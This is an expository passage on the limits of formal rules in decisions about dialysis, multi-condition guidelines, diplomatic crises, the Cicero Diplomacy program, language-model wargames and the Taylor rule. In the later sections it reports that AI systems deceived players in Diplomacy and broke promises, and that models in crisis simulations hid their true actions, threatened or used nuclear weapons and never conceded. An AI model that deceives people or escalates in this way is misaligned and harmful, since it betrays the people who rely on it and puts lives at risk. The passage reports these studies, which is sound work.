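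HealthDay's *Prep for Conservative Management, Dialysis Yield Similar Results in Older Patients* (2026) reports that the dialysis group averaged 1.472 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and the conservative management group 1.354. The adjusted difference was 0.147, equivalent to about 54 days in full health, and the researchers did not find either approach superior. Fergus Caskey, who led the trial, concluded that "neither should be the default".

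The trial is good evidence about whether to prepare for dialysis, but weaker evidence about whether to start it or continue conservative management once the kidneys have failed. Only 28% of the people who prepared for dialysis went on to start it, according to UA.News' *UK study finds no advantage to preparing for dialysis*, and patients in both groups were more likely to die of something else than to need it. An average over the whole group can therefore hide a large effect on a minority. If dialysis gave each of those 28% an extra half a QALY, and nobody in the other group had dialysis, the averages would differ by only 0.14 QALYs.

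### Equal totals and different lives

The QALY is a formal standard of success. It gives definite values to *u* in the formula from the first section, so anyone with the data can calculate which option scores higher. But two options with the same score can be very different for the patient. Three years at a quality of 0.5 come to 1.5 QALYs, and so do two years at 0.75. A woman who wants to see her granddaughter graduate in two and a half years has a strong reason to choose the longer life, while a woman who mainly wants to stay out of hospital may prefer the shorter one.

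Patients differ in what they value most in treatment. *A choice experiment of older patients' preferences for kidney failure treatments* found three groups, which may prioritise survival, avoiding hospital or receiving care in a dialysis centre. Overall, participants preferred treatments with better survival, but only if they could keep their abilities and found the place and frequency of treatment acceptable.

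In a choice experiment, people choose between imaginary treatments, and researchers infer from their choices how much weight they give to each feature. A clinic could do the same for one woman and use her own weights to calculate the best option. This would be better than using everyone's average, but it assumes that her weights are already fairly stable, and her choices would be about a life she has only imagined.

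Doctors' own preferences are not a safe substitute for the patient's. In a survey mentioned in the review of 11 studies, doctors were often more likely to choose dialysis for themselves than for their patients. They may have pictured themselves as fitter than their patients or valued the extra time differently.

Al-Muhaiteeb (2025) reports in *Conservative Kidney Management in Elderly Patients Not Receiving Dialysis* that the 2024 international guidelines treat conservative care as a reasonable option for patients who do not want dialysis or a transplant. The rule is explicit, but applying it depends on what the patient wants, and she may still have to work that out.

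### Gorovitz and MacIntyre on necessary fallibility

Even a patient who knows exactly what she wants depends on her doctors' predictions. In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some error in these predictions would remain however far medicine advanced and however careful doctors were. They called the source of this error "necessary fallibility" and distinguished it from the limits of medical knowledge and carelessness, which people tend to blame when a prediction goes wrong.

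Their argument depends on the difference between an ice cube and a hurricane. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a hot oven, because ice cubes are all much alike and their past makes no difference. No two hurricanes are alike, and what happens to one depends on its history and on whatever it meets, such as melting icebergs or a change in the temperature of the deep sea. To understand a hurricane perfectly, a meteorologist would also have to understand the polar ice cap and the Gulf Stream, which interact with their own surroundings, including the hurricane. The laws of nature govern all of this, but nobody knows beforehand which laws and conditions will matter.

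Gorovitz and MacIntyre think patients are more like hurricanes than ice cubes, in that even the best general statements available about them are true only "characteristically and for the most part". For example, the smallpox vaccine caused a dangerous reaction in about one person in 1,200. A doctor who vaccinates that person has reasoned correctly and ignored no known fact. Even a doctor who knew every general principle medicine could discover would sometimes harm a patient, because those principles don't include the patient's history and circumstances.

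One objection is that this is just ignorance. A prediction always needs starting conditions as well as laws, and doctors don't know all the starting conditions. Gorovitz and MacIntyre reply that the idea of starting conditions suits a laboratory, where scientists have shut out most outside influences, but not a patient who goes home to an environment nobody controls. Their reply anticipates what Oreskes and colleagues later wrote about open systems, but it doesn't completely answer the objection. Gorovitz and MacIntyre accept that someone who knew every law and the complete state of the world could have perfect knowledge of the hurricane, so the obstacle is still a lack of knowledge. They do show that medicine could never supply all the missing knowledge, which is enough for their practical conclusions.

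### How far better data can shrink the gap

A more practical reply is that doctors don't need perfect predictions, and better data can keep improving the ones they have. Suppose 1.2 million people are due to have the vaccine, and 1,000 of them would react badly. Researchers develop a blood test that picks out 12,000 people, including 900 of the 1,000. If doctors vaccinate only the others, the risk for each person vaccinated falls from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 11,880. However, 11,100 people miss a vaccine that would have done them no harm, and 100 still react badly.

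Gorovitz and MacIntyre can accept this. They said the size of the gap between actual and perfect prediction was an empirical question, and that the answer differed for weather forecasters and vets. They therefore wanted doctors to keep systematic records of their errors. Few doctors did, and Gorovitz and MacIntyre knew of only one profession, British horse-racing journalism, that published all its successes and failures.

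Their argument establishes that the gap never fully closes, but how much this matters depends on the treatment. For a vaccine with a risk of 1 in 11,880, it may hardly matter. It matters more for the frail woman, whose diabetes, heart and family circumstances all affect how she will do on dialysis.

The word "error" is also problematic. If smallpox is a serious enough threat, vaccination was the right decision for all 1,200 people, including the one it harmed. The outcome for that person was bad, but nobody with only the same information should have decided differently. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objects that on this theory some errors follow simply from the inductive character of medicine, and he thinks this has counterintuitive consequences.

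Necessary fallibility affects both doctors and formulas. Gorovitz and MacIntyre do value experience of one individual over time, which might favour a family doctor who has known the woman for 20 years. But the studies that followed Meehl's give little reason to expect that doctor to predict better than a formula.

### Five guidelines for one patient

Guidelines also create a problem for patients with several diseases, because committees usually write them for one disease at a time. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with five conditions of moderate severity: osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. They worked out what would happen if her doctors followed the guidelines for all five, choosing the cheapest and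 simplest treatment wherever the guidelines left a choice.

She would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times. At 7 a.m. she would use an inhaler and check her feet and blood sugar. Once a week she would also take a drug for her bones then, and have to sit upright for 30 minutes afterwards. She would take eight more medicines with breakfast, and her last scheduled dose would be at 11 p.m. The medicines would cost her $406.45 a month without insurance. She would also have 14 other things to do, including exercising, keeping to a diet and protecting her joints.

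Some of the recommendations would work against each other:

| Recommendation | Possible conflict |
|---|---|
| Naproxen for osteoarthritis | Raises blood pressure and makes her diuretic less effective |
| A diuretic for high blood pressure | Raises blood sugar, though probably only slightly |
| Aspirin because of her diabetes | Increases the risk of bleeding when taken with naproxen |
| Calcium for osteoporosis | May reduce the amount of her bone drug in the blood |
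| Weight-bearing exercise for osteoporosis | The diabetes guideline advises caution if she has advanced nerve damage |

The woman is imaginary, so the study can't show how often real patients end up with such a regimen or whether it harms them. Boyd and colleagues had to use their own judgement where a guideline was not explicit. They believe other doctors would have arrived at a similarly complex plan.

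The search for these conflicts can be formalised. Twelve medicines make 66 pairs, and a computer with a table of known interactions can check all of them in an instant. Resolving a conflict is harder. If the naproxen is raising her blood pressure but is also the only thing that lets her walk to the shops, someone has to decide whether the walking is worth a higher risk of a stroke. None of the five guidelines covers that decision, because each was written for treating one disease.

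Boyd and colleagues were especially worried about schemes that pay doctors for following guidelines. A doctor who agreed with the woman to drop four of the medicines could lose money for it, even if she was better off. Such schemes might also discourage doctors from taking on patients like her.

### What guideline writers did next

Guidelines have changed since then, but less than Boyd and colleagues hoped. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets the standard for most of the United Kingdom. All but one gave some advice about patients who also had another condition, but only 11 explicitly mentioned people with multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on how to adapt their care.

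The guidelines mentioned 30% of the possible pairs of conditions that affect the same part of the body, such as two heart conditions, but only 7% of the pairs from different parts of the body. Some of those pairs may need no special advice. But covering every pair would still leave larger combinations. The list that Pretorius and colleagues started with has 60 conditions, which can form 5,461,512 different combinations of five. No committee could write a guideline for each, and most combinations would have too few patients for a trial. Boyd and colleagues had already warned that guidelines for combinations of diseases would be unwieldy and have little evidence behind them.

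NICE took a different approach in its guideline on multimorbidity (having two or more long-term conditions). The guideline uses exact rules to identify people who may need special attention, such as anyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines. A person who needs more than five seconds to walk four metres may be frail. After that, the guideline mostly sets out what the doctor should find out, rather than which treatments to give. The doctor should ask how treatments affect the patient's daily life and which goals matter most to her, such as staying independent, avoiding a stroke or living longer. The doctor and patient then agree a plan.

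The guideline also warns that the evidence behind recommendations for single diseases often comes from people who have only that disease and take fewer medicines. A medicine may help someone less if they already take several. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of a stroke over ten years, and each of three medicines removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first lowers her risk to 15%, the second to 11.25% and the third to about 8.4%. Any of the three would prevent five strokes per 100 such people if taken alone, but fewer than three if added to the other two. If her heart failure is likely to kill her within two years, she may get little benefit from any of them.

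The doctor can calculate all of this, and the results give good reason to ask whether the third medicine is worth taking. The answer depends on how much the patient minds taking it.

### Checking advice when the patient sets the goal

A hospital can only partly check whether its doctors follow a guideline that asks them to take account of a patient's own priorities. NICE's *Multimorbidity*, a standard for judging the quality of care, includes the statement that patients with a management plan have opportunities to discuss their values, priorities and goals. An inspector can find out whether the discussion took place much more easily than whether the doctor listened or whether the plan suits the patient.

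The same difficulty affects tests of AI advice. In Hall and Eiers's experiment, a solver could check every answer about the machine. When a patient later has a biopsy, examiners can compare a model's diagnosis with the pathologist's report. Neither kind of answer key exists for the advice "start dialysis", and grading the model's explanation with a rubric would not settle whether the advice was right. A high score in diagnosis would be a good reason to use a model for diagnosis, but only indirect evidence about its advice on dialysis.

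Researchers can partly overcome this problem by letting patients define success. *A cluster randomized controlled trial (GOAL trial) evaluated a comprehensive geriatric assessment* (2026) describes a trial in 15 Australian kidney clinics, which tested whether a thorough assessment by specialists in old age helps frail patients achieve goals that matter to them. Researchers can fix the scoring method before the trial begins and leave the goals open. This works well for a goal such as walking to the shops again, because it is easy to see whether the patient has reached it.

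Judging treatment by the patient's own goal works less well if the goal changes. Suppose a woman says in January that she wants to live as long as possible, and starts dialysis. By March she is too tired to see her friends and says she would rather have a few good months at home. The treatment is still succeeding by her January goal, but her doctors would be wrong to continue it for that reason. They would also be wrong to stop after one bad week, and no scoring method can establish when she has really changed her mind.

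## Diplomatic decisions in crises that do not repeat

Diplomats choose their moves against opponents who are also trying to anticipate them, often in a crisis that has no close precedent and will not happen again. A government that publishes exactly how it will respond to threats helps its opponents plan around the response, whereas publishing a dialysis guideline does not make patients' kidneys worse.

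A reacting opponent does not by itself put a decision beyond formal rules. Suppose a country has one battalion to guard two mountain passes, and losing the northern pass would cost it three times as much as losing the southern one. If the general always guards the north, the enemy will come through the south. But the general can guard the north at random, with a probability *q* that makes the enemy's expected gain the same at either pass:

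$$3(1-q)=q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

The general could publish this rule in a newspaper without helping the enemy, as long as nobody revealed where the battalion was that night.

A formal calculation needs a complete list of options and a value for each. Diplomats often lack both, and part of their job is to add to the list. Two governments that are stuck over a border may reach a deal once somebody brings in fishing rights, which neither had thought of as part of the dispute.

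Diplomats also have to interpret signals that the sender may have left vague on purpose, so as to be able to back down. After North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the United States called up 13,000 reservists and moved an aircraft carrier into the waters off Korea. In *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*, an essay he wrote shortly before becoming national security adviser, Henry Kissinger asked whether the call-up showed that the Americans meant to act or that they were overextended. An input model could record both moves exactly without settling which interpretation was right.

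*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 argument that leaders' biases systematically distort how they interpret an adversary's intentions, and that hostility can spiral even from harmless beginnings. For example, a country that fears attack buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour takes this as preparation for war and buys missiles too, which seems to confirm the original fear. A concession might stop the spiral, but it might also encourage a neighbour that really was planning to attack. As with patients whose files look the same, no procedure can distinguish a frightened neighbour from one planning to attack by looking at missile purchases alone.

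### The problem of conjecture

Kissinger called the choice between acting on a guess and waiting for proof the "problem of conjecture". The Strategist's *Conception and conjecture in statecraft* describes his view that governments have the most room for creative action when they know least, and that few options are left by the time a crisis has made the facts clear.

His best-known example was 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that treaties required him to keep demilitarised. Simplifying a good deal, France and Britain faced this choice:

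| | Hitler wants a European empire | Hitler wants only the Rhineland |
|---|---|---|
| Drive his troops out | Peace, after a costly operation | Peace, after a costly operation |
| Wait | A world war | Peace, at little cost |

The two results in the first row are the same, so governments that had driven the troops out would never have learned from the outcome whether they had needed to. Kissinger says something similar about deterrence. Nobody can show why an attack did not happen, and the longer peace lasts, the easier it is to argue that the enemy never meant to attack.

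When governments act early against a possible threat, they make it harder to learn a general rule from the record. If they had acted early against 20 rising powers and all 20 had stayed peaceful, the record would not show how many would have gone to war without that action. Doctors can use a randomised trial to find out what would have happened without treatment, but nobody can randomly choose which crises governments meet with firmness and which with concession.

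The gap is sometimes smaller than Kissinger's example suggests. Once archives open, historians can learn from documents what a leader intended, though not what he would have done under different pressure.

### The two letters of October 1962

On 15 October 1962, American analysts identified Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba in spy-plane photographs. A week later President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On the evening of 26 October he received a long private letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second, stiffer letter, which also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

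Kennedy's advisers did not know which of Khrushchev's two letters to believe. Hard-liners might have overruled him overnight, or he might have decided that he could get better terms. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot.

Kennedy replied publicly to the first letter. He wrote that, as he read it, Khrushchev was proposing to remove the weapons under United Nations supervision in return for an end to the blockade and a promise not to invade. Khrushchev had not stated these terms explicitly. That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador in private that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles.

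An answer key for the crisis, written on 15 October, could have stated the aim of getting the missiles out without a war and listed the main options, such as an air strike, an invasion, a blockade and private talks. Even a trade was foreseeable, because Kennedy's government had been looking into how to remove the Jupiters that August. For problems of this kind, Hofmann and Hahn (2007), in *Is It Appropriate to Use the Objective, Rational Decision-Making Framework*, also recommend listing the assumptions on which a plan depends and the warning signs that one of them has failed, and replacing a big decision with a series of small ones to avoid irreversible mistakes. The blockade fits that advice, since it left Kennedy free to attack later.

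No guide written beforehand could have specified how to interpret the two letters Khrushchev sent Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. A general rule might have covered them, but the obvious candidates conflict. The ordinary bargaining rule that a later offer replaces an earlier one would have required Kennedy to answer the second letter, while a rule of accepting the least demanding terms would have favoured the first. Kennedy publicly accepted the first letter, on terms he had partly written himself, and privately conceded the main demand of the second. Someone could turn that response into a rule for future crises, but a Soviet leader who knew the rule could send two letters whenever he wanted a secret concession.

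Hindsight can partly show which choices in a crisis were better. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade Cuba. Historians now know that the Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops there, several times the American estimate, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons. Invading was therefore a much worse option than it seemed at the time.

Hindsight is less helpful for identifying the better answers. *From Script to Stage* (2025), which uses the Cuban missile crisis as the setting for a simulation with language models, lists traceable outcomes among the crisis's advantages. But people can trace only the outcome of what Kennedy did. They can't observe whether Khrushchev would have settled without the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, or whether openly trading those missiles for the ones in Cuba would have damaged the NATO alliance, as some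 advisers feared. *Ergodicity*, an article on the economist John Kay's website, argues that in such cases even hindsight may not separate good choices from bad ones, because a leader may have been lucky. People also disagreed about whether the result was good, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, considered it a defeat.

### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports the figures his advisers gave him. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, most people said about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting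 "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a range of probabilities is no different from a single number for the purpose of choosing between actions. They imagine two urns that look the same. One gives a 40% chance of drawing a winning red marble and the other an 80% chance. Somebody who picks an urn at random has a 60% chance of winning, and should bet as if there were one urn with 60% red marbles. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%.

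We can use this to see whether the advisers' disagreement mattered. Let *G* be the gain from a raid that finds bin Laden and *L* the loss from one that finds somebody else, both compared with doing nothing. Ignoring the chance that a raid might fail even if he was there, Obama should go ahead if the probability *p* satisfies

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the gain from success is twice the loss from failure, the threshold probability is one third, and everyone except the adviser at 30% has reason to support the raid. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is two thirds, and the decision depends heavily on whether Morell or the team leader is right.

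Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend that analysts say how far an estimate might move if they gathered more evidence. Suppose another month of surveillance had a 60% chance of raising an estimate from 60% to 90%, and a 40% chance of lowering it to 15%. Waiting would be attractive, unless the secret might leak. If the estimate would probably stay at 60%, there would be little point in waiting.

Obama ended one discussion of whether bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan by calling it 50-50, a flip of the coin. Friedman and Zeckhauser took him to mean that the odds were about even. Kay and his fellow economist Mervyn King, who responded to their article in *The Point Of Probabilities*, are more sceptical. They think he meant only that he had to decide without knowing. Obama's later explanation fits both readings. In a television interview quoted by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation"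 and then said that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

Whatever Obama meant, a president who would order the raid at 95% and cancel it at 5% is relying on a probability, with a threshold somewhere in between. The sceptics' stronger point is that some questions have no probability that anyone can usefully estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves set aside cases in which nobody can define all the possible answers. Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a yes-or-no question about the present, but how Pakistan would react to a raid on its territory was much closer to the cases they set aside.

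Bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, so the team leader's estimate of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and an estimate of 30% gets 0.49, where lower is better. One event cannot show that the team leader was the best judge, because an analyst who said 95% about every suspicious compound would have got the same score. Forecasting tournaments use many questions for this reason.

### Diplomacy as a board game

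In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, making promises that the rules do not require them to keep, and then write down their moves in secret. All the moves take effect at once.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy with people and negotiated with them by typed message. Meta trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 online games. A separate planning program used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves and choose Cicero's own. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or would reveal too much.

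The planner could not simply look for the strongest moves, because people will not cooperate with a player whose behaviour they find bizarre. It therefore balanced the expected value of a move, *u*(*a*), against how often people would play it in that position, *τ*(*a*), and chose move *a* with a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

A larger *λ* keeps play closer to human habits. Suppose people keep a certain promise 90% of the time, and breaking it would be worth one point more than keeping it. The formula gives a probability of breaking the promise of about 23% when *λ* = 1 and about 86% when *λ* = 0.25.

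Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human players' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Payne notes that work on Diplomacy also revealed a troubling tendency to deceive.

The board game Diplomacy includes opponents who react, private promises and lies, so Cicero's success at it is good evidence that a program can make decisions that involve them. The game leaves out the part of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis settlement that nobody could have listed in advance. Its rulebook defines every legal move, so a player can't invent a new one, such as withdrawal under United Nations inspection. Players also have no voters or parliaments to satisfy, and they know exactly what a supply centre is worth, whereas Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the value of the missiles in Turkey.

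### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since tested more general language models in invented crises, where the models can draw on far more than a game's rulebook. The meaning of the results depends on what the researchers scored.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely language models agreed with experts. The researchers asked 214 national security specialists, in 48 teams, to advise the American president in a scenario involving a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same scenario. For each of 21 possible actions, the researchers tested whether a model's teams chose it about as often as the human teams did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

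In a wargame designed by Lamparth and colleagues, the oldest and weakest model agreed with the experts most often, even though it was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. The game was designed to have no best action, and nobody scored the experts' choices, so agreement does not show that a model chose well. The simulated teams also imitated people poorly. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the teams' actions.

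Other studies measure how language models tend to act. An early one was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight simulated nations in the earlier study chose from 27 set actions over 14 days, and no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

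The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has built two larger tests with the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) puts different countries into 400 scenarios to make 66,473 questions. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. One of the three, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly chose to threaten force when that was an option, so part of its apparent aggression came from the limited choice of answers.

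*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents the second test, which has 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. Eight newer models answered 9,514 versions of these scenarios five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and the test has no answer key to judge it against.

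The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who switches between the two when asked the same question again is unreliable, even if nobody knows the right answer. Irrelevant changes to a prompt can also affect the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same scripted history of nine rounds of escalation and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

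Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of their nuclear questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as Kennedy had in his reply to Khrushchev. A test with fixed options can't measure how good a model is at finding such conditions.

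Payne's simulation scored the success of three language models that played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. On the last turn of one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons, citing its habit of threatening more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects, but the pattern that had helped to predict GPT-5.2's actions clearly failed on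 the turn with the highest stakes.

Winning the simulation is a doubtful standard of success, because a nuclear strike could win a game. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. Payne suggests that training may make models unlikely to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may have contributed, since every game had a winner and a loser. In October 1962 both governments made concessions, and each could tell its own people that it had got what it wanted.

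## Economic policy rules and the behaviour they change

A central bank usually wants people to know how it will respond to inflation, whereas a government in a nuclear crisis may want to hide how it will respond to a threat. Firms that expect the bank to raise interest rates when prices climb too fast have less reason to raise their own prices in anticipation, so the bank has a motive for publishing a rule. But whoever writes the rule needs a model of how people behave, and people may behave differently once they know the rule.

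### Uncertainty without odds

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die, and an insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting fires among thousands of similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar decisions to count. Knight called the manufacturer's probability figure an estimate, because it has no valid basis in any class of cases.

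A business can budget for a risk. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 parcels go missing each year and each loss costs 50 euros, the firm can add 1 euro to the price of every delivery. A manufacturer can't calculate a similar surcharge for being wrong about a factory. Knight thought profits and losses arise from such mistakes about the future.

He did not think that estimates were worthless, or that any decision was completely unlike all others. People also judge how reliable their own estimates are, and employers judge managers by how their past decisions turned out. Forecasting tournaments do this systematically.

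In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), the economist John Maynard Keynes used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. But he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

People have to invest without knowing the future, so they fall back on conventions. They assume the future will be like the present, current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and the majority is better informed than they are. But if most investors are copying one another, their agreement rests on very little information, and their confidence can collapse suddenly. An economist who measures how investors respond to interest rates in calm years may therefore be measuring behaviour based on a convention that will not survive a panic.

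Some of Keynes's examples are stronger than others. Forecasters can now give useful odds on whether a war will start within the next year. They can also give a probability for the price of copper in twenty years, but testing their skill at such forecasts would take several lifetimes.

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived these ideas in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Kay's article *Ergodicity* distinguishes puzzles, which are completely specified and have an answer all competent observers will accept, from mysteries, in which some of the options may be unknown. Goldman Sachs faced a mystery when it had to decide how much capital to hold against an extreme crisis. The bank survived 2008, but the article attributes this to a government rescue, so its survival does not show that it held enough capital.

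Kay and King recommend studying how good decision-makers work and relying more on narratives, meaning explanations of what is going on. Sam Savage, whose father devised the distinction between small and large worlds, agrees in his review for Probability Management that nobody can build a reliable model of a whole economy. But he warns against narratives that ignore probability. He defends simple models by comparing them to a paper aeroplane, which teaches an engineer more about flight than a detailed plastic model that can't fly. Savage is promoting his own modelling method, but he is right that a narrative can mislead as badly as a model. One such narrative was that house prices never fall everywhere at once, and a bank could have used a simple calculation to estimate how much it would lose if that was false.

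### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

While Knight and Keynes were concerned with what nobody knows about the future, the economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with facts that somebody knows but the person in charge does not. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships, and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Each has useful knowledge of a particular time and place. To send that knowledge to a central planner, a statistician would have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

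Prices solve part of the problem. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and a cannery that has never heard of the mine starts to use less. Other users do the same or switch to substitutes, which become more valuable. None of them needs to know why the price rose, and a new use for tin would have had the same effect.

Hayek allows that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result as the market. His argument is mainly about getting the information for the calculation, so a faster computer would not answer it. He is also arguing against directing every firm from the centre. A central bank tries to do much less, and it can set an interest rate without knowing which ships are half empty.

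### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, controls most directly. If π is inflation over the past year, *r*\* the neutral real interest rate and *y* the output gap, all in per cent, the rate should be

$$i=\pi+r^*+0.5(\pi-2)+0.5\,y$$

The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Taylor set it at 2%. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. A negative gap means workers and machines are idle.

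With inflation at 4%, an output gap of −1% and a neutral rate of 2%, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5%. If inflation then rises by one percentage point, the interest rate rises by one and a half. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, and people spend less.

The arithmetic is completely specified, but nobody can observe the neutral rate or the output gap. If the neutral rate is 0.5%, as many economists came to believe in the 2010s, the rule gives 5% instead of 6.5%. If the neutral rate is 2% but the output gap is −3%, it gives 5.5%. On a loan of 300,000 euros, the difference between 6.5% and 5% is 4,500 euros a year in interest.

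In *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, Taylor (1993) writes that operating a policy rule requires judgement and "cannot be done by computer". He suggested that Federal Reserve staff could include the result of his formula in their briefings, or that the Fed's policy committee could follow the formula's general principles without the exact numbers. He opposed deciding policy from scratch at every meeting, with no plan for the future.

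Taylor tested this approach on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The price of oil more than doubled by mid-October, pushing up prices in general. Following the formula literally would have meant raising the interest rate, which would have been a mistake if the increase was about to reverse. Taylor points to the futures market, where people agree today on a price for oil to be delivered later. While the current price rose by $25 a barrel, the price for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4. Traders evidently expected the shortage to pass. A policymaker could learn this from one price, much as Hayek's cannery does, without knowing what each trader knew.

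A few months earlier, interest rates on ten-year American government bonds had jumped by three quarters of a point. Investors might have been expecting more inflation, which would have been a reason for the Federal Reserve to delay cutting its own rate. But German rates had risen even more, and Germany was about to reunify, which would require a great deal of borrowing. Economists had to think of unification as a possible cause themselves before they could use models to check whether it could plausibly explain a rise of that size. They found that it could.

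Each of these facts could become an input to a longer formula. Taylor expected some improvements of this kind, but doubted that any formula could cover all the evidence needed to tell a temporary rise in prices from a lasting one. This is also an example of McCarthy's qualification problem, although here the committee has weeks rather than seconds to look for what is missing.

### Data that change after the decision

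Taylor's formula attracted attention because it matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well. But Taylor used figures that statisticians had revised after those decisions were made. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) recalculated the formula's interest rates using the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had at the time.

The formula's results with the staff's estimates differed from those based on later data by up to almost two percentage points. Much of the difference came from the output gap. The staff had put it at −1.25% on average over the six years, but in the 1994 data it averaged only −0.23%. The formula also matched actual policy less closely with the staff's estimates. Predicting each quarter that the interest rate would stay the same would have been more accurate.

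The figures were also slow to settle. The formula's recommendation for the quarter in which the committee had to act could change by as much as 1.7 points over the following year. In 1992 officials could not even be sure that the recession was over. It had ended in March 1991, but the organisation that dates American recessions did not announce this until December 1992.

Revised data can also mislead people who judge the decisions afterwards. In 1992 the interest rate seemed lower than the formula required, and observers said this was because the Federal Reserve was helping an economy held back by financial problems. Orphanides found that, on the data available at the time, the rate was higher than the formula required.

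He also found that rules based on the staff's forecasts of inflation and output described policy better than Taylor's rule did. Such a rule is still explicit, but much of the judgement has moved into the forecasts, because forecasters can take account of a war or a change of government.

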